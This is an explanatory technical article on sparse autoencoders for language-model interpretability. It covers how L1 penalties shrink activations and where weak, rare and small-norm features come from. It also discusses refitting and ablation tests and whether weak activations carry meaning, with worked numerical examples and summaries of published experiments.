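# Weak and rare features in sparse autoencoders: whether they matter for reconstruction, and how to test it by removing them after training

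## What are weak, rare and small-norm features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. For every token (a word or part of a word), the language model computes a long list of numbers at each layer, called the activation vector. The SAE rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers hope each feature corresponds to something a person could name, such as text in Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge.

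People do this because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons. The concepts interfere little with each other if their directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few concepts are present at a time. If this hypothesis is right, interpreting an activation vector requires finding the directions and working out which of them are present on a given token, and how strongly.

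The dictionary therefore has to be larger than the vector. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used up to about 34 million features for a middle layer of the production model Claude 3 Sonnet. Normally, that many coefficients could not be recovered from a much shorter vector, because infinitely many combinations give the same sum. Recovery is feasible only if nearly all the coefficients are zero, so SAE training penalizes non-zero ones.

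### The autoencoder and its loss

Write $x$ for the activation vector on one token. The encoder computes one number per feature, the feature's activation:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ measures how well the input matches one feature, and the encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ shifts how good the match must be before the feature fires. The decoder then rebuilds the vector:

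$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), and the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant added to every reconstruction. Some versions, including that of Templeton and colleagues, do not subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ before encoding, but this does not affect anything below.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise, on average over many tokens,

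$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the activations. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the size of this sum. Penalizing the number of active features would be preferable, but *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) notes that this count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimize it directly. The sum is an imperfect substitute because penalizing it also reduces the activations of features that the reconstruction needs, an effect called shrinkage. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that ReLU alone does not make the code sparse, because it keeps small positive values.

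Researchers have since tried other activation functions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, train TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token and need no L1 penalty. JumpReLU sets values below a positive threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Decode Research's library documentation, *Training SAEs*, describes it as state of the art. Both designs deliberately discard small activations, so it matters whether those activations carried useful information.

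### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. If three tokens activate 4, 5 and 6 features, L0 is 5. L0 counts an activation of 0.001 the same as an activation of 50.

The reconstruction error, or MSE, is the average squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. For $x = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{x} = (3, 3)$, the squared distance is 1. (Bricken and colleagues also average over the entries of the vector, which would give 0.5 here.) The MSE depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always guessing the mean activation. If that guess has an error of 10 and the SAE has an error of 1, the normalised MSE is 0.1.

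A low MSE doesn't guarantee that the language model still works, because even a small error can affect something the model's output depends on. Patched loss tests this more directly. It is the model's next-token cross-entropy on ordinary text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation at one layer and the remaining layers run as normal. If the untouched model has a loss of 3.0 and the patched model has a loss of 3.2, the SAE raises the loss by 0.2.

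Loss recovered puts this cost on a percentage scale, where zeroing the activation scores 0% and the untouched model scores 100%:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{untouched}}}{L_{\text{zeroed}} - L_{\text{untouched}}}$$

With a zeroed loss of 5.0, the SAE above recovers $1 - 0.2/2.0$, or 90%. If zeroing the layer instead raised the loss to 13, the same SAE with the same patched loss would recover 98%. Gao and colleagues' 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 recovers 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 with that SAE patched in only matches the loss of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. So a high percentage is weak evidence of a good SAE, and small differences near 100% can mean large differences in loss.

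These quantities trade off against each other, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, include results for SAEs with 131,072 features on a one-layer model:

| Penalty coefficient $\lambda$ | L0 | Normalised MSE | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 0.031 | 98.3% |
| 5 | 38.7 | 0.066 | 96.4% |
| 10 | 20.1 | 0.131 | 91.4% |

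Going from 100 active features per token to 20 lowers loss recovered by about 7 points and roughly quadruples the error. The three rows are separately trained SAEs, so these changes don't isolate the value of the 80 weakest features. The SAE with 20 active features may have learned a different dictionary, and the heavier penalty also shrinks the activations that remain.

### Weak, rare and short

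Three different properties can make a feature look negligible, and people often run them together.

A weak activation is a small non-zero value of one feature on one token. The same feature can fire at 0.1 on one token and at 8 on the next, so a list of "weak features" needs a rule for which features count as weak, such as a low maximum or average activation.

A feature is rare if it fires on very few tokens, regardless of how strongly it fires on them. Bricken and colleagues call the share of tokens on which a feature is non-zero its feature density, and typical densities in their dictionaries run from about one token in a thousand to one in a million. Their Arabic-script feature is rare but can fire strongly. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so the feature can fire on at most about 0.16% of all tokens. Its activations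 go above 5, and in that range 98% of the tokens are Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it never fired over a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, and about 65% in the one with 34 million. A dead feature contributes nothing on that sample, but a feature that fires once in a million tokens is not dead and needs a separate test.

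A small-norm feature has a short decoder vector, so one can identify it from the weights without running any text. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a blog post about SAEs trained on GPT-2, reports many such features and suggests that they act as small corrections to larger vectors. This is a guess based on a histogram of norms. The SAE in the post was also unusual because it squashed every activation into the range from 0 to 1, so a feature could never add more than the length of its decoder vector. An ordinary ReLU activation has no upper limit, so a feature with a short decoder vector can still make a large contribution if its activation is large enough.

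### What a feature adds on one token

The decoder equation is a sum, so on each token feature $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\,d_i$, its activation times its decoder vector. This contribution has length $f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$. To ablate (switch off) a feature, Bricken and colleagues subtract $f_i(x)\,d_i$ from the model's own activation on every token of a text. They then run the rest of the model and record how the prediction of each token changes.

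Neither factor means much alone. Take one feature, multiply its row of encoder weights and its encoder bias by some positive number $c$, and divide its decoder vector by $c$. Since $\text{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\text{ReLU}(z)$, the recorded activation becomes $c f_i(x)$, while the contribution is

$$c f_i(x) \cdot \frac{d_i}{c} = f_i(x)\, d_i$$

If the activation was 0.2 and the decoder vector had length 1, setting $c = 10$ changes the activation to 2 and the length to 0.1, and the contribution still has length 0.2. The feature looked weak before and now looks strong but has a small norm. The reconstruction is the same on every input, and so are L0, MSE, patched loss and loss recovered.

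The L1 penalty does change, and this creates a loophole. Using $c = 1/10$ instead cuts the feature's share of the penalty to a tenth and costs nothing in accuracy. Left alone, training could keep shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors until the penalty hardly mattered. Bricken and colleagues close the loophole by holding every decoder vector at length 1, which also means that their SAEs have no small-norm features at all. Templeton and colleagues leave the lengths free and charge for the product:

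$$\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\|_2$$

The factor $c$ cancels out of this product, so rescaling gives no advantage. They then use "feature activation" for the product $f_i(x)\|d_i\|$ rather than the encoder's raw output. Anthropic's recipe for converting a trained SAE of this kind to unit-length decoder vectors is the rescaling above with $c = \|d_i\|$. It multiplies each feature's encoder weights and bias by the length of its decoder vector, then divides the decoder vector by that length. The converted SAE makes the same predictions, and each recorded activation is now the length of that feature's contribution.

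"Weak" has a fixed meaning only when the decoder norms are fixed or each activation is multiplied by its feature's decoder norm. In an SAE with free norms, deleting all activations below 0.1 without first multiplying by the norms applies a cutoff in arbitrary units.

The scale of the input also matters. Gao and colleagues scale each activation vector to length 1, so a feature with an activation of 0.5 and a unit-length decoder vector contributes a vector half as long as the input. Templeton and colleagues scale theirs so that the average squared length equals the number of entries. A vector with 4,096 entries then has a typical length of 64, and the same contribution is less than 1% of that length. A cutoff from one SAE therefore needs to be adjusted for input scale before it is applied to another.

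### One token with five active features

Suppose five features fire on a token, their decoder vectors are all perpendicular to each other, and their contributions to the reconstruction have made-up lengths of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. By Pythagoras, the squared length of the reconstruction (leaving out the decoder bias) is the sum of the squared lengths of the contributions: 64 + 16 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 85.25.

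| Feature | Recorded activation | Decoder norm | Length of contribution | Share of squared length | How often it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 8 | 75.1% | 1 token in 100,000 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18.8% | 1 in 50 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.7% | 1 in 1,000 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2% | 1 in 200 |
| E | 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 1 in 20 |

Feature A is rare but dominates this token. E is common and has the second-highest recorded activation, but it has almost no effect because its decoder vector is short. D is weak on this token. Deleting D and E removes two of the five active features but only 1.5% of the squared length. Deleting the two features with the lowest recorded activations, D and B, removes 20% of the squared length.

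Averaging over text ranks the features differently. If each feature contributed the same amount every time it fired, A would add 64/100,000 = 0.00064 to the squared length of an average token and E would add 0.25/20 = 0.0125, about twenty times as much. Any measure that averages over all tokens will make A look dispensable, even though the reconstruction of this token would be very inaccurate without it.

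The example makes deletion look less harmful than it can be in practice, for two reasons. First, real decoder vectors are not all perpendicular; Bricken and colleagues find clusters of related features with small angles between them. If D's vector were at 60 degrees to A's, dropping D would reduce the squared length by 9, instead of by 1 as the table implies. Second, real tokens can have far more than five active features; the SAEs of Templeton and colleagues average somewhat under 300 per token. If the token above had 200 more perpendicular contributions, each as short as E's, together they would make up 37% of the squared length, even though each one alone is trivial.

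The length of a contribution is also only a proxy for its effect on the language model's output. In a one-layer model, a feature acts almost linearly on the output, so a larger activation has a larger effect. Bricken and colleagues think this usually holds in deeper models too, but say they have no conclusive argument for it.

Many active features may do very little. Anthropic reports cases in which training for twice as long with half as many features changed the MSE and the L1 term by less than 1% while L0 fell by 30%. But this is again a comparison between two training runs, and the second SAE could have adjusted its remaining features to make up for the missing ones. To rule out such adjustment, one can set the small terms of a trained SAE to zero without retraining it, then measure how much the reconstruction and the model's predictions change.

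## Why does training leave so many weak activations?

The L1 penalty increases the loss in proportion to the size of each activation. This sets the smallest activations to zero, but it also lowers all the others by a fixed amount, which turns medium-sized activations into weak ones.

### What the penalty does to one feature

Take a feature whose decoder vector $d$ has length 1. Suppose the activation vector, after subtracting the decoder bias, equals $c\,d$ plus a remainder perpendicular to $d$. Here $c$ is the feature's true coefficient, meaning how much of that direction the vector really contains. If the SAE records an activation of $f$, the squared error is $(c-f)^2$ plus the squared length of the remainder, which $f$ cannot change. The best $f$ therefore minimises

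$$(c - f)^2 + \lambda f \quad \text{over } f \geq 0$$

The slope of this expression is $-2(c-f) + \lambda$, which is zero at $f = c - \lambda/2$. If $c$ is below $\lambda/2$, the slope is positive everywhere in the allowed range and the best choice is zero. So

$$f = \max(0,\; c - \lambda/2)$$

This rule is known as soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.4$ it subtracts 0.2 from everything:

| True coefficient | Recorded activation | Share lost |
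|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.8 | 7% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 100% |

In the third row, recording the full 0.3 would give a penalty of 0.12 and no error. Recording 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.04 and an error of 0.04, for a total loss of 0.08. Recording zero gives no penalty and an error of 0.09. The loss is lowest at 0.1, even though this leaves out two thirds of the component.

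Weak activations thus lose the largest share of their value, and a recorded 0.1 can stand for a component three times as large. The rule also fills the range just above zero, because every true coefficient between 0.2 and 0.3 is recorded as a value between 0 and 0.1. A penalty on the number of active features would leave that range empty. With a penalty of 0.09 per active feature, the best choice would be to record $c$ in full whenever $c^2$ exceeds 0.09 and zero otherwise, so no activation would fall between 0 and 0.3. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that, in general, a shifted ReLU is the exact solution under an L1 penalty, while JumpReLU and TopK are the exact solutions under penalties on the number of active features.

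An ordinary SAE encoder can do the subtraction with an encoder row equal to $d$ and a bias of $-\lambda/2$. *Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) noted this equivalence between a biased ReLU and an L1 penalty ten years before researchers widely applied SAEs to language models.

The best $f$ doesn't depend on how often the feature fires. If the feature is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, both the error and the penalty scale with $p$, so in this simple model a rare feature shrinks exactly as much as a common one of the same strength.

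### Weak activations that the penalty does not cause

Some weak activations would remain even without the penalty, because the encoder measures each feature with a dot product, and features whose directions are not perpendicular contribute to each other's measurements. Suppose feature A is present with a coefficient of 4, feature B is absent, and the cosine between their directions is 0.1. If B's encoder row equals its decoder vector, the dot product for B is 0.4. With an encoder bias of $-0.2$, B fires at 0.2 even though it is absent.

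A large dictionary has many such pairs. The largest dictionary of Bricken and colleagues has 131,072 features in 512 dimensions. If the features' directions were random, about 1,500 would have a cosine above 0.1 with any given direction. This is only a rough guide to scale, because trained directions aren't random and encoder rows can differ from decoder vectors in ways that cancel some of the interference.

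Overlap can also make a strong feature look weak. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse SAEs with no L1 penalty. In one example, two concepts with true values of 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions. They mostly cancel in the activation vector, and the SAE records 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second. In another, three concepts with values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 sit at 120 degrees to each other, and the SAE records 0.3 for the first and 0 for the other two.

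In the first example, the activation understates the concept even though the reconstruction is perfect. The activation vector contains only the difference between the two concepts, and 0.2 is the correct value for rebuilding it. Cui and colleagues also prove that the problem disappears when concepts are so sparse that two almost never occur together, so its importance in a real language model depends on how often opposed concepts occur on the same token.

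The ReLU makes interference harder to filter out because its positive outputs can be arbitrarily small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe a feature whose encoder reading is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. Suppose the readings are about 1.4 when it is present and at most 0.4 when it is absent. With no further bias, all the positive false readings become weak activations. Lowering the bias by 0.4 removes them, but the SAE then records about 1.0 instead of 1.4. Lowering it by 0.2 leaves some of the weak activations and still reduces the true reading to about 1.2. JumpReLU avoids this trade-off by using a separate threshold.

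TopK SAEs can produce weak activations for another reason. They use exactly $k$ features on every token, which Gao and colleagues list as a limitation. When a token needs fewer than $k$, the remaining places can go to features that barely match it.

Weak activations also come from leftover error, which may be their most important source for this topic. No dictionary captures an activation vector completely. Let $r$ be the part that the strongly active features leave unexplained, and let $a = d \cdot r$ be its overlap with another feature's direction $d$. If that feature fires at $f$, the squared error changes by $f^2 - 2af$ and the penalty grows by $\lambda f$. This is the same minimisation as before with $a$ in place of $c$, so the best activation is $\max(0, a - \lambda/2)$. A feature unrelated to the token's meaning can therefore lower the loss by firing weakly, as long as its overlap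 with the error exceeds $\lambda/2$. In *Jumping Ahead*, the gain from a feature that only just fires is likewise proportional to the overlap between its decoder vector and the leftover error.

Small corrections of this kind can add up. Suppose the leftover error has a squared length of 1, and ten mutually perpendicular features each overlap with it by 0.3. With $\lambda = 0.4$, each feature fires at 0.1 and reduces the squared error by $0.09 - 0.04 = 0.05$. Together, the ten features halve the squared error, although the squared lengths of their contributions sum to only 0.1.

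The L1 penalty also does little to discourage splitting one strong activation among near-duplicates. Ten features with almost the same direction, each firing at 0.1, incur the same total penalty as one feature firing at 1. Splitting across perpendicular directions does increase the penalty, because two perpendicular features firing equally need activations of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, to produce a vector of length 1. Bricken and colleagues found clusters of features with small angles between them, so near-duplicates do occur in practice.

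These sources matter for deletion because activations with the same recorded value can have very different effects on the error. If $r$ is now the error of the full reconstruction, deleting an activation $f$ with a unit decoder vector changes the squared error by

$$f^2 + 2f\,(d \cdot r)$$

If a component's true value is 0.3 and the SAE records it as 0.1, the overlap $d \cdot r$ is 0.2 and deleting the feature raises the error by 0.05. If the feature instead fires at 0.1 by mistake in an otherwise perfect reconstruction, the overlap is $-0.1$ and deleting it lowers the error by 0.01. The recorded activation is 0.1 in both cases, so we can't distinguish them from the activation alone.

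### How much shrinkage do trained SAEs have?

In 2024, Wright and Sharkey measured shrinkage in SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They trained one SAE with 2,048 features on the output of each of the model's six layers, where the activation vector has 512 entries. Their loss divides the squared error by the number of entries, so the amount the penalty subtracts grows with that number. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) restates their result as a true activation $g$ becoming $g - \alpha n/2$, where $\alpha$ is the penalty coefficient and $n$ is the number of entries. With Wright and Sharkey's coefficient of 0.002, each activation should lose about 0.51, in the units of Pythia's activations.

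In five of the six layers, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the inputs. Part of this shortfall would exist even without shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the conference version of their Gated SAE paper, that an unbiased but imperfect reconstruction is also shorter than its input. For example, if the squared error is 20% of the input's squared length, an unbiased reconstruction has 80% of the squared length, or about 89% of the length.

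They propose a measure that avoids this problem:

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\hat{x} \cdot x]}$$

The single multiplier that minimizes error when applied to all reconstructions is $1/\gamma$. In the one-feature example, the SAE records a true coefficient of 1.0 as 0.8, so $\gamma = 0.8$. On a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues find that $\gamma$ is below 1 for standard L1-trained SAEs and falls further as $\lambda$ rises. Gated SAEs, which apply the penalty only when determining which features are active, have a $\gamma$ close to 1.

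Wright and Sharkey's stronger evidence comes from trying to undo the shrinkage. They inserted one adjustable multiplier per feature between the encoder and the decoder, froze the encoder so the same features would fire on the same tokens, and continued training without the sparsity penalty. They reported the change in MSE and in added perplexity, which is the rise in perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) caused by patching the SAE into the model.

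| What they trained further | Reduction in MSE | Reduction in added perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The whole SAE, with the penalty still on | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Only the multipliers | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Multipliers and decoder | 8.8% | 24.1% |

The first row is a control showing that extra training alone does almost nothing. Correcting activation sizes accounts for about two thirds of the full gain. The decoder version also let the decoder vectors change direction slightly, so the 9% and 24% figures don't measure shrinkage alone.

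A single multiplier per feature also can't fully correct both strong and weak activations. Restoring a recorded 0.8 to 1.0 takes a factor of 1.25, while restoring 0.1 to 0.3 takes a factor of 3. When one feature fires at both strengths, the strong activations dominate the squared error, so the best multiplier is close to 1.25 and the weak activations stay far too low. This kind of fine-tuning therefore probably corrects weak activations the least.

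Wright and Sharkey then found that the fine-tuning scaled up frequent, weakly firing features the most, using the SAE from layer 5 and leaving out nearly dead features. If training subtracts a constant, weaker features should need larger multipliers, and frequency should not matter. As predicted, the scaling was negatively correlated with the logarithm of a feature's average strength ($-0.71$). Contrary to the prediction, it was also correlated with log frequency (0.79). With the other variable held fixed, these correlations weakened to $-0.50$ and 0.65.

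It's not clear why frequency matters. Wright and Sharkey considered one way rarity could lower activations. A rare feature's readings contain proportionally more interference, and noise in a measurement lowers the coefficient that a regression assigns to it. But this happens in the encoder, which they had frozen, so fine-tuning could not have corrected it. A simpler possibility is that rare features received fewer updates during fine-tuning and hadn't converged. Wright and Sharkey warn that very rare features may need longer training. Either way, the result doesn't prove that rare features are unaffected by shrinkage.

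### Refitting the values on each token

Gao and colleagues use a more flexible test, because it chooses a new value for each active feature on each token instead of one multiplier per feature. They run the encoder, save the set of features that fire, and freeze both that set and the decoder. They then search for the non-negative activations that minimise the squared error. If $D_S$ contains the decoder vectors of the active features and $y$ is the activation vector minus the decoder bias, the problem is

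$$u^* = \underset{u \geq 0}{\arg\min}\; \|D_S\, u - y\|_2^2$$

Gao and colleagues solve it approximately by gradient descent. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) solves the same problem with a standard least-squares solver and rejects any solution that fails a set of numerical checks.

In ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, refitting raises activations on average, as the soft-threshold formula predicts. In TopK SAEs, the changes are smaller and have no consistent direction. Refitting noticeably improves the MSE and the language model's next-token loss for both types of SAE, but the refitted ReLU SAEs still do worse than the TopK SAEs.

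Refitting also improves TopK SAEs, which have no penalty to correct for, so that improvement must have another cause. An SAE encoder computes all its activations with one matrix multiplication, and a slower search can usually find a better combination. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) calls this difference the amortisation gap. Part of the improvement from refitting in a ReLU SAE therefore comes from correcting ordinary encoder error, and only the consistent upward shift in activations is a clear sign of shrinkage.

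Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, repeated the test on a toy model that squeezes 32 known concepts into vectors of 8 numbers, using SAEs with about 4 active features per input:

| SAE | Average change in activations | Reduction in MSE |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The effects go in the same direction as those Gao and colleagues reported, but their sizes are unlikely to carry over to language models. If refitting reduced the L1 SAE's average error in Bal's results by 91%, the error would fall from about 0.014 to 0.0013, well below the unrefitted TopK SAE's 0.011. Four adjustable values can fit a large part of an 8-number vector almost regardless of which features they belong to. Wright and Sharkey's SAEs had between 13 and 81 active features for vectors of 512 numbers, so refitting would have far fewer values to adjust relative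 to the vector's size.

### Why better values close only part of the gap

Refitting can change how strongly the active features fire, but it can't add a feature that the encoder left out. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a true component of 0.2 is set to zero, and it stays at zero because the test freezes the set of active features. The penalty causes this loss as well as the shrinkage of the surviving features, so the refitting test understates the penalty's total damage.

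False activations make the comparison worse for ReLU SAEs. Suppose two SAEs both average 50 active features per token, but 15 of the first SAE's 50 are weak responses to interference. The first SAE effectively represents the token with 35 features, while the second uses 50. Refitting can reduce the 15 false activations to zero, but it can't replace them with useful features.

The penalty may also make the dictionary itself worse, because it affects the encoder and decoder directions throughout training, and adjusting activations afterwards doesn't change those directions. To test how much this matters, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a standard SAE for the one-layer model, and trained only a multiplier and a shift for each feature's activation. The shift can add back a constant, which Wright and Sharkey's multipliers could not. This removed the shrinkage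 as measured by $\gamma$, but explained only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage in loss recovered. The rest must come from better directions for detecting features or for rebuilding the vector.

Separating detection from rebuilding is harder. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also replaced the encoders with a slower search algorithm that picked features from each trained dictionary. Gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most sparsity levels, although the best standard dictionary was about as good as the best Gated one. The standard SAE's own encoder fell further short of the search algorithm than the Gated encoder did, and correcting for shrinkage did not remove all of the difference. This suggests that poor feature selection is a large part of the problem, at least for the best standard dictionary.

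Experiments on other kinds of SAE don't settle why training leaves so many weak activations. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies SAEs with a parameter-saving decoder, finds that the encoder and a search algorithm choose about 82% of the same features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) attributes the problem to the dictionary, because replacing the encoder with an iterative solver did not close the gap to a method that learned its own dictionary. Its tests cover small problems with at most 200 underlying variables, so I would put more weight on the language-model results here.

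An L1 penalty does cause shrinkage, which is easy to detect, but it probably does more harm by making the autoencoder choose the wrong features and learn worse directions.

Refitting can also be used to repair an SAE after deleting features. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* first prunes its SAEs, then fine-tunes the decoder and a multiplier for each feature, noting that this may also repair flaws the pruning introduced. This improves the SAE, but a removal test has to measure the error before refitting.

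## Does a feature mean the same thing when it fires weakly?

A weak activation can be a faint signal of a real concept, interference from other features, or a small correction to leftover error. If interference were the main source, features would often fire weakly on text unrelated to their usual meaning. Researchers have checked this by reading texts that activate a feature, sorted by activation strength. The results are a large part of why weak activations are often considered noise.

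### Specificity at high and low strength

Bricken and colleagues measured specificity, meaning how often a concept is present when its feature fires. They could measure this automatically for their Arabic-script feature because Arabic letters have their own character codes. The feature is almost perfectly specific when it fires strongly, but only 25% of the tokens that barely activate it are Arabic script.

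Arabic script is so rare in the training data that it is about 190 times as likely as usual even when the feature is barely active, although about three quarters of these weak activations are on other text. How specific the weak activations are also varies between training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random seed, and its SAE had a very similar Arabic feature (activation correlation 0.91) that was more specific for activations between 0 and 1. So at least some of the impurity comes from the particular model and dictionary, not from anything about Arabic.

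A feature's weak firing can look like a mistake because the test for its meaning is too narrow. To check a feature for DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used a test that accepted only strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low strengths the feature often fired where the test found no DNA. But in the random examples they looked at, the test was wrong in all but two of the cases where it and the feature disagreed. For instance, it had missed sequences containing spaces. The feature also fired on characters that introduce a sequence, and switching it off there made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed.

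Most features have no automatic test, so an annotator scored 412 activation ranges by hand, without knowing which came from features and which from neurons. Each range was one of 11 equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation. Higher intervals fitted the proposed interpretation better than lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a learned direction may sit at a slight angle to the ideal one. Suppose a feature's encoder row has a cosine of 0.95 with the right concept's direction and 0.31 with an unrelated concept's direction. Ignoring the bias, the right concept at strength 8 gives a reading of 7.6, and the unrelated one at the same strength gives 2.5. The strong activations are then all correct, while the weak ones mix the unrelated concept with faint instances of the right one.

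Templeton and colleagues studied more abstract features, so they asked a language model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well each activating text matched the feature's description:

| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | Vaguely related, or related only to a distant part of the passage |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to its surroundings |
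| 3 | A clean match for the highlighted text |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* used Claude 3 Opus to rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four features matched that feature's description. The four were chosen because they were easy to describe. Opus rated strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, and its ratings fell as the activations got weaker. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fires weakly on other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. A feature for transit infrastructure fires strongly on trains, tunnels and ferries, and weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts.

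Templeton and colleagues list several possible causes. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature might fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas. In either case, the weak activations would carry information. Alternatively, the SAE might separate concepts badly, overlapping directions might interfere inside the language model itself, or the description might be slightly wrong. The ratings aren't enough to tell these causes apart. Templeton and colleagues still expect very weak activations not to mean much, partly because they could round small activations to zero without substantially increasing reconstruction error.

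One can read the same plots more pessimistically. Scores of 0 and 1 are so common at low activations that only activations above roughly 0.3 to 0.4, on the plots' own scale, look like reliable signs of the feature's concept, and only a small fraction of activations are that strong. Text needs only a vague connection to the concept to score 1. The median activation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature appears to fall on text that Opus rated irrelevant to the bridge. If so, the feature's name describes only its rare, strong activations.

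How bad this is depends on what you count. Suppose a feature fires 900 times with an activation of 0.5, 90 times at 3 and 10 times at 7.

| Strength | Share of activations | Share of summed activation | Share of summed squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 57% | 15% |
| 3 | 9% | 34% | 53% |
| 7 | 1% | 9% | 32% |

The median activation is weak, but weak activations supply only 15% of the squared length that this feature adds to reconstructions (assuming its contributions are perpendicular to those of other features). Bricken and colleagues weight by activation, as in the third column, and find that most of the Arabic feature's total activation falls on Arabic script, though its weakest activations mostly do not. A feature can therefore be unreliable on most tokens where it fires and still contribute mainly where its label fits.

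### Sampling by decile

In automated interpretation, a language model usually reads texts that activate a feature and writes an explanation, and then a model uses the explanation to predict where the feature fires on new text. The choice of texts matters in both steps. Researchers often scored explanations on a mixture of the strongest activations and random text, which left weak activations almost untested.

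Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, instead sort a feature's activations by strength, split them into ten groups of equal size and draw ten examples from each. This is a much harsher test than using equal intervals. In the made-up feature above, the nine weakest groups contain only activations of 0.5, while sampling the three strengths equally would give the ten strongest activations a third of the weight.

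On a test set of over 500 features, explanations written from only the strongest examples were short and specific. They were the best at rejecting text on which the feature did not fire, but their accuracy fell steeply towards the lowest deciles of activation strength. Explanations written from examples across the whole range lost less accuracy in those deciles but were sometimes too broad to be informative. So some of the apparent noise in weak activations comes from basing the explanation on only the strongest ones. This probably doesn't account for all of the noise, because accuracy was still lower for weaker activations when the explainer had seen weak examples.

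Some researchers avoid the problem by ignoring weak activations when they interpret features. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the contexts in which a feature fires above a threshold, set at 15 in its experiments, and reports a tradeoff between the number of interpretable features and their quality when choosing that threshold. The resulting scores describe only how a feature behaves above the threshold.

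In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) test features without using explanations, because a poor explanation can make a clear feature look confusing. They show an evaluator five short texts, four of which activate the feature at strengths from the same decile, and the evaluator has to find the one that does not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small open model, and were right 65% of the time on average and 78% in the highest deciles.

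Language models did the same task on more examples. Their accuracy was up to 20% higher in the top decile than in the bottom one, but was still well above chance in the bottom decile. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% throughout. This last result is partly circular, because a feature needs decent scores across most deciles to count as highly interpretable. But a third of the features scored above 80% in the human test, so such features aren't rare.

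These were TopK SAEs that keep only the 32 largest activations per token. Even their weakest recorded activations were larger than those of thousands of other features on the same token, whereas a ReLU SAE records any activation above zero. The bottom decile of a ReLU SAE's activations could easily be worse.

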